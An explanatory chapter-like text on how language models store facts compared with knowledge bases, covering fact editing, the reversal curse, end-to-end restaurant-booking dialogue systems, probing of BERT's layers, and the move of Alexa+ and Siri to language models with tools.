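Elhelo and colleagues also found a reason why written reasoning helps recall. In Gemma 2, removing a format's own set lowered the accuracy of immediate answers about landmarks by 20 to 72 per cent, but by only 12 to 30 per cent when the model wrote out its reasoning first. Removing another format's set damaged the written reasoning more than the immediate answers. The model apparently reaches the fact by several routes when it reasons in writing, so it can still answer if it loses one.

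### Correcting a fact in the weights

Suppose a company moves its headquarters from Lyon to Milan. In a knowledge base, someone changes one triple. Given a rule that a company is based in the country containing its headquarters, the program will then also place the company in Italy.

Editing a network's weights with a method such as ROME can change unrelated facts, but it can also fail to change related ones. According to Berglund and colleagues, ROME's developers found that its edits did not work in both directions. The edited model might give Milan as the company's location but omit the company from a list of those based there. Elhelo and colleagues cite earlier work in which edits often failed to carry over to related questions, so the model might also still answer "France" when asked for the company's country.

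Their results suggest that editing a model's answer to open questions may leave its old multiple-choice answer in place. Similarly, a model edited to remove private or dangerous information may stop giving it directly but still reach it by reasoning in writing. Tests of an edit therefore have to go beyond the question used to make it and include other wordings, other formats, the reversed question and a few consequences of the edited fact, although no list of these is complete.

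### People and knowledge bases contradict themselves too

Few people can recite the alphabet backwards as fast as forwards. People also sometimes can't recall a name they know, and they remember things better when the question resembles the way they learned the answer. If such lapses don't show that people lack knowledge, it seems unfair to treat similar lapses as evidence that networks lack it.

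This is a good reply to anyone who takes one contradiction as proof that a network knows nothing. It works less well for the invented composers, where reversing the question reduced accuracy from almost perfect to zero. Berglund and colleagues knew of no effect that stark in people. Someone who has learned that Uriah Hawthorne composed "Abyssal Melodies" may be slow to recall his name, but will usually manage it. A person who notices a contradiction can also correct the belief behind it. A model can correct itself within a conversation, but that doesn't change its weights, so the next user may get the old answer.

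Hand-built knowledge bases also contain contradictions, because different people enter facts at different times. If one person enters Amsterdam as Adriaan Pauw's birthplace and another enters The Hague, the knowledge base has two answers to one question. A builder may also have stored the company's country as a separate triple and forgotten to update it after the company moved to Milan. In one respect contradictions do more harm in a knowledge base than in a network, since in classical logic every statement follows from a contradiction. Cyc avoided this problem by weighing arguments for and against an answer.

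The remaining difference is how people can find the contradictions. A program can list everyone in a knowledge base who has two birthplaces and show the entries to someone who can delete one. Contradictions that emerge only after long chains of rules are harder to find, and no program is guaranteed to find them all in a logic as expressive as Cyc's. But people can read the entries, and the wording of a user's question doesn't change them. BERT had no such entries to list and delete, so Elazar and colleagues found the answers "Madagascar" and "Luxembourg" only by trying other wordings.

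Developers can give a network some of this advantage by storing its answers. Elazar and colleagues mention a system that records a language model's answers in a separate memory and resolves conflicts between them.

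## What became of the pipeline

In the restaurant pipeline, an engineer can trace a wrong answer to one stage, much as they could trace a contradiction in a knowledge base to one entry. They can then fix and test that stage without changing the others.

The drawback is that errors compound, as they do in Cyc's long arguments. If five stages each work 95 per cent of the time and fail independently, all five work only $0.95^5$, or about 77 per cent, of the time. For the whole chain to reach 95 per cent, each stage would have to reach almost 99 per cent. Real failures are rarely independent, since a mumbled request is probably hard for several stages at once, so the total is somewhat better than 77 per cent. A later stage can also correct an earlier one's mistake if the earlier stage passes on several possibilities instead of a single guess. Niu, Lu and Penn (2022), in *Does BERT Rediscover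 a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, point out that the pioneers of machine translation wanted every stage to pass on as much ambiguity as it could.

End-to-end training removes the hand-built interfaces where such information is lost, and it adjusts every part to improve the final result. But when an end-to-end system books the wrong restaurant, it may have no intermediate result that an engineer can read to find out why.

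### Restaurant bookings with a right answer

The chat networks of 2015 were hard to evaluate, because most remarks have many acceptable replies. In *Learning End-to-End Goal-Oriented Dialog*, Bordes, Boureau and Weston (2016) chose a task that hand-built programs already did well. They wrote a simulator that generated conversations about booking a restaurant from a knowledge base of cuisines, locations, prices, ratings, addresses and phone numbers. A program doing the task had to ask for missing details, send a formal query to the knowledge base and use the results.

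The learned systems had 1,000 training conversations per task and no labels for slots or state. At each turn they picked a reply or a query from 4,212 candidates. The table gives the percentage of correct replies and, in brackets, the percentage of conversations with no wrong replies. The nearest-neighbour system retrieves the most similar message from the training conversations and repeats the reply to it.

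| Task | Hand-written rules | Nearest neighbour | Memory network | Memory network with type labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for details and send a query | 100 (100) | 55.1 (0) | 99.9 (99.6) | 100 (100) |
| Update the query | 100 (100) | 68.3 (0) | 100 (100) | 98.3 (83.9) |
| Offer restaurants, best rating first | 100 (100) | 58.8 (0) | 74.9 (2.0) | 74.9 (0) |
| Give the address or phone number | 100 (100) | 28.6 (0) | 59.5 (3.0) | 100 (100) |
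| Full conversations | 100 (100) | 57.1 (0) | 96.1 (49.4) | 93.4 (19.7) |
| Real users talking to older programs | 33.3 (0) | 21.9 (0) | 41.1 (0) | 41.0 (0) |

The rules' perfect scores are weak evidence about how well rules work in general, because the simulator built all its users' messages from 43 sentence patterns, and anyone who knew the patterns could write rules to match. With real users, a set of 28 rules got only a third of the replies right, and the memory network did better. No system got every reply right in a whole real conversation, but that test was partly unfair. The older programs in the recordings made mistakes and behaved inconsistently, so nobody could have predicted all their replies.

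In the simulated full conversations, the memory network chose 96.1 per cent of its replies correctly but completed only 49.4 per cent of the conversations without a mistake. The program replies 18 times in an average conversation, and $0.961^{18}$ is about 49 per cent. End-to-end training had stopped errors from compounding between the stages of a pipeline, but they still compounded between turns. The close match is partly luck, since the same calculation for the version with type labels predicts 29 per cent and the actual figure was 19.7 per cent. In practice a user can also correct a wrong reply, so one mistake needn't ruin a booking.

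The type labels were a small piece of explicit knowledge. Without them, the memory network was poor at giving out phone numbers, because different phone numbers have similar word vectors and a new restaurant has no trained vector. Bordes and colleagues added seven special words, one for each kind of entry in the knowledge base. If a candidate reply contained a phone number that also appeared in the conversation or the query results, the program added the word for "phone number" to that reply. Accuracy on that task rose from 59.5 to 100 per cent. In full conversations about cuisines and cities missing from the training conversations, the labels raised accuracy from 65.5 to 77.7 per cent, but the network still didn't complete any conversation without an error. The labels also didn't help the network sort restaurants by rating, which a database can do with a single command.

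### A trainable system with a database in the middle

Wen, Vandyke and colleagues (2016), in *A Network-based End-to-End Trainable Task-oriented Dialogue System*, kept much of the pipeline's shape but replaced most of its stages with networks. Their system helped people find one of 99 restaurants in Cambridge, England. It handles each message in five steps:

1. An LSTM turns the message into a vector that represents what the user wants.
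2. A set of trackers, one per slot, estimates how probable each value is, for example that the food is Thai.
3. An ordinary database query uses the most probable value for each slot.
4. A policy network combines the message vector, the trackers' estimates and the number of matching restaurants.
5. Another network writes a reply with placeholders, and the program replaces them with the restaurant's real name, address or phone number.

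Because of the placeholders, the network never has to learn a phone number. Wen and colleagues used "end-to-end trainable" more loosely than usual, to mean that every module learns from data "except for a database operator". They first trained the trackers on slots that people had labelled, then kept them fixed while training the rest. Choosing the single most probable value for the query also blocks the correction signal, as choosing a single sentence did in the first memory networks.

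Wen and colleagues collected about 680 conversations for roughly $400 by having some online workers play the customer and others the system. With so little data, the labelled slots mattered a great deal. A version without trackers for the details users asked for, such as the address, found a suitable restaurant in about 90 per cent of the test conversations but completed only 31 per cent of the tasks, because it often failed to give those details. Adding the trackers raised task completion to 75 per cent, and improvements to how the system wrote and chose its replies raised it to 84 per cent. They accepted that more data might also have helped the version without these trackers.

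They also built a conventional program with hand-written rules for comparison. Over 164 conversations, users considered their task done about equally often with both (97 per cent for the trained system and 95 for the rule-based one), but they preferred the trained system in 50 per cent of cases and the rule-based one in 24. Liu and Lane (2017), in *An End-to-End Trainable Neural Network Model with Belief Tracking*, described another trainable restaurant system that also tracked the state of the conversation and queried a knowledge base.

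### Why chat could drop the database and booking couldn't

Wen and colleagues also trained two plain sequence-to-sequence models on the same conversations. The models could write replies in the style of a restaurant service, but they had no database to search, so nobody could score them on finding the right restaurant.

Lack of space in the weights isn't the reason. Phone numbers in Cambridge differ in their last six digits, which take about 20 bits to store, so 99 phone numbers take about 2,000 bits. Allen-Zhu and Li measured a rate of 2 bits per weight, at which a thousand weights could hold all 99.

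A plausible answer is enough for small talk, such as the subtitle network's reply that it was a lawyer, but a phone number has to be correct. Bookings also depend on facts that change by the minute, such as whether a table is free at eight tonight, while a network's weights reflect the world as it was during training. Most importantly, booking a table means changing a record, which a network doesn't do just by writing "Your table is booked." The restaurant has to check every other customer's request against that same record.

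These reasons don't apply to the other stages. Understanding "somewhere downtown" or wording a polite reply draws on patterns that many examples share, and the language doesn't change from hour to hour.

### Classical stages inside BERT

A network without designed stages may still develop some. Language-processing programs traditionally worked out parts of speech first, then grammatical structure, then meaning. Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, looked for this order in BERT. They left its weights unchanged and trained a series of probes for each task. The first probe could use only the initial word vectors, and each later one could use one more of BERT's layers. The gain from layer $\ell$ is

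$$\Delta(\ell)=\text{Score}(\ell)-\text{Score}(\ell-1)$$

and the layer at which BERT resolves a typical example, the expected layer, is

$$\bar{E}=\frac{\sum_{\ell}\ell\,\Delta(\ell)}{\sum_{\ell}\Delta(\ell)}$$

Suppose a probe's score improves by 6 points at layer 1, by 3 at layer 2 and by 1 at layer 10. The expected layer is then (6 + 6 + 10)/10, or 2.2.

On average, the order matched the one in textbooks. Parts of speech came earliest, followed by phrases, grammatical links between words, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing). But individual sentences often departed from this order. In a sports report that began "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", probes on the early layers labelled Toronto as a city. Once later layers had identified Toronto as what got "smoked", the probes labelled it as a team instead. A strict pipeline couldn't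 make this correction, because it finishes recognising names before it works out the roles.

Later work weakened the case for the order itself. *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First* (Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend, 2021) found that the results depended on how many words each test example spanned. BERT resolved grammatical links in earlier layers than names when the examples were equally long, but in later layers when the links were long and the names short. Varying the lengths could produce 196 different orders for the same seven tasks.

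Niu and colleagues objected to the averaging. In Tenney and colleagues' data, the largest gain for every task came within the first four of BERT's 24 layers, and for six of the eight tasks it came in the first. The supposedly late tasks were mostly those whose gains were spread evenly over all the layers, and an even spread pushes the average towards the middle even if BERT works on meaning from the start. Niu and colleagues judged the claim of a pipeline "at best, inconclusive" and thought BERT might equally well process grammar and meaning in parallel.

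The idea has survived in a weaker form. *What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020) reports a similar order in a Dutch model, but with the information for each task spread across layers. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) uses different methods and partially confirms that large language models process syntax before semantics.

People sometimes cite such results when arguing about whether language processing needs the classical stages. That argument involves two claims. The first is that engineers don't have to build the stages, and the evidence is that language models handle ordinary sentences well without a hand-built parser. This evidence holds whatever researchers find inside the models. The second claim is that networks learn the stages by themselves, and the evidence for it is mixed.

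Even if networks do learn the pipeline's stages, a probe can't show how the networks use them, as Tenney and colleagues acknowledged. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) tested 32 open models in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* and found that how well a probe could extract syntax from a model did not predict how well the model did on tests of grammar. A learned stage also lacks the main advantage of a designed one, which is a defined output that an engineer can check and repair.

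### Questions that the booking form doesn't cover

A database answers only the questions its designers expected. A user who has found a hotel may want to know whether it takes dogs, and most booking databases have no field for that. The answer is often on the hotel's website. Kim, Eric and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Domain APIs*, a paper from Amazon's Alexa group, added such questions to a collection of booking conversations, together with 938 questions and answers from websites. The database still handled the bookings, and a new branch with three stages handled the rest:

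1. Detecting that the database can't answer. A BERT classifier caught 99.4 per cent of these questions.
2. Choosing the right passage. BERT's first choice was correct 83.4 per cent of the time, compared with 51.1 per cent for the better of two keyword searches.
3. Writing the reply. GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, wrote it from the conversation and the passage.

This system was again a pipeline, with a trained transformer at each stage. If the first two stages fail independently, GPT-2 would receive the right passage about 83 per cent of the time. This estimate is optimistic because BERT chose only among passages about the correct hotel or service in the second-stage test. The third-stage test always supplied GPT-2 with the correct passage. Testing each stage separately shows which one needs work, but doesn't measure how often users get a correct answer.

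GPT-2 made mistakes even with the right passage. When the passage listed only street parking for a restaurant, GPT-2 replied, "Yes it does." Without passages, it could be confidently wrong, as when it wrote that a restaurant accepted all major credit cards, though the restaurant took only two kinds and preferred cash. Judges found replies written with passages more accurate than those written without them in 22.6 per cent of cases and less accurate in 17 per cent, with the rest tied. Kim and colleagues considered this gap small and wanted more varied passages, with information a model couldn't have memorised in training. Many hotels have similar policies, so a model can often guess them without a passage.

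### One language model with tools

A large language model can do the work of several of the old pipeline's stages by continuing a single text. It reads the whole conversation, so it doesn't need a separate tracker to record that the user asked for somewhere cheap. When it needs data, it writes a query, which developers call a tool call. Another program runs the query and adds the result to the text, and the model continues with its reply.

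The frame has partly survived in the tools. A developer who offers a booking tool has to describe its inputs, which are slots such as restaurant, date, time and number of people. But the model now works out how a user's words fit those slots, and if no tool covers a question about toddlers, it can answer from a web page.

Tests of such agents usually check the database as well as the wording. In τ-bench, a test from 2024, one language model plays a customer of a shop or an airline, while the agent under test follows written company rules and uses tools to look up and change orders. The agent succeeds only if the database ends up in the correct state, so it fails if it refunds the wrong item, even if its message to the customer is polite. The test also measures how often an agent succeeds at the same task on all of several attempts, which is more useful to a company with thousands of customers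 than the best result from eight attempts. If its failures were independent, an agent that completes a task 90 per cent of the time would complete it eight times in a row only 43 per cent of the time.

### Siri and Alexa

Apple's and Amazon's assistants were for years the best-known staged systems. Each sorted a spoken request into one of a fixed set of intentions, filled that intention's slots with details from the request, and passed the result to a program that set a timer or played a song. Both companies have since switched to language models for understanding requests.

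Amazon announced Alexa+, its new version of Alexa, in February 2025, and by October 2026 all Prime members could use it free, according to Hively's *Amazon Prime comes with an Alexa upgrade you should know about* (2026). Alexa+ can order an Uber or buy tickets through Ticketmaster, but it must use those companies' own systems to do so. iClarified's *Amazon Unveils AI-Powered Smart Home Toolkit, MCP Integrations for Alexa+* (2026) reports that Amazon has given outside developers more ways to connect their services, including the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for describing tools to language models.

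Amazon is also working on an agent called Moonraker, which would carry out several connected actions from one request. Citing internal documents seen by Business Insider, Bonggolto (2026) reported in *Amazon's next Alexa upgrade could handle complex tasks* that Moonraker's processors could cost more than $100 million in 2026 and that Amazon was debating whether to delay the agent or scale it back. Each added action also makes the whole request more likely to fail, as each added stage did in the pipeline, unless the agent notices a failure and tries again.

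Apple presented its rebuilt Siri in June 2026. It runs on a custom version of Google's Gemini model, as Stan (2026), in *Apple rebuilds Siri on Google AI and Nvidia chips at WWDC*, reported. Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, stressed at a technical briefing that Siri doesn't use Google Search as a knowledge base. Luis A. (2026), in *Apple quiere dejarlo claro*, an account of that briefing in Spanish, described the parts that Apple has built around the models:

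- The System Orchestrator coordinates each request and decides which resources it needs. This was roughly the job of the old policy stage.
- The App Toolbox carries out actions inside apps.
- The Spotlight Semantic Index finds material among the user's own content.

Siri can also use what is on the screen. Even a larger model would need the index, because Apple could hardly retrain the model whenever someone receives a message.

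Cost is another reason to keep some parts explicit. TechNews' *亞馬遜重整 Alexa+ 架構，逐漸用自家模型取代 Anthropic Claude 以壓低 AI 支出* (2026), again based on documents obtained by Business Insider, reports that Amazon has been moving Alexa+ from Anthropic's Claude to its own models to cut its AI spending. Amazon has also been storing answers for reuse and giving more "deterministic" responses, so that fewer requests need a model. For a simple request such as a ten-minute timer, the old method of filling a slot and running a command is cheap and gives the same result every time.
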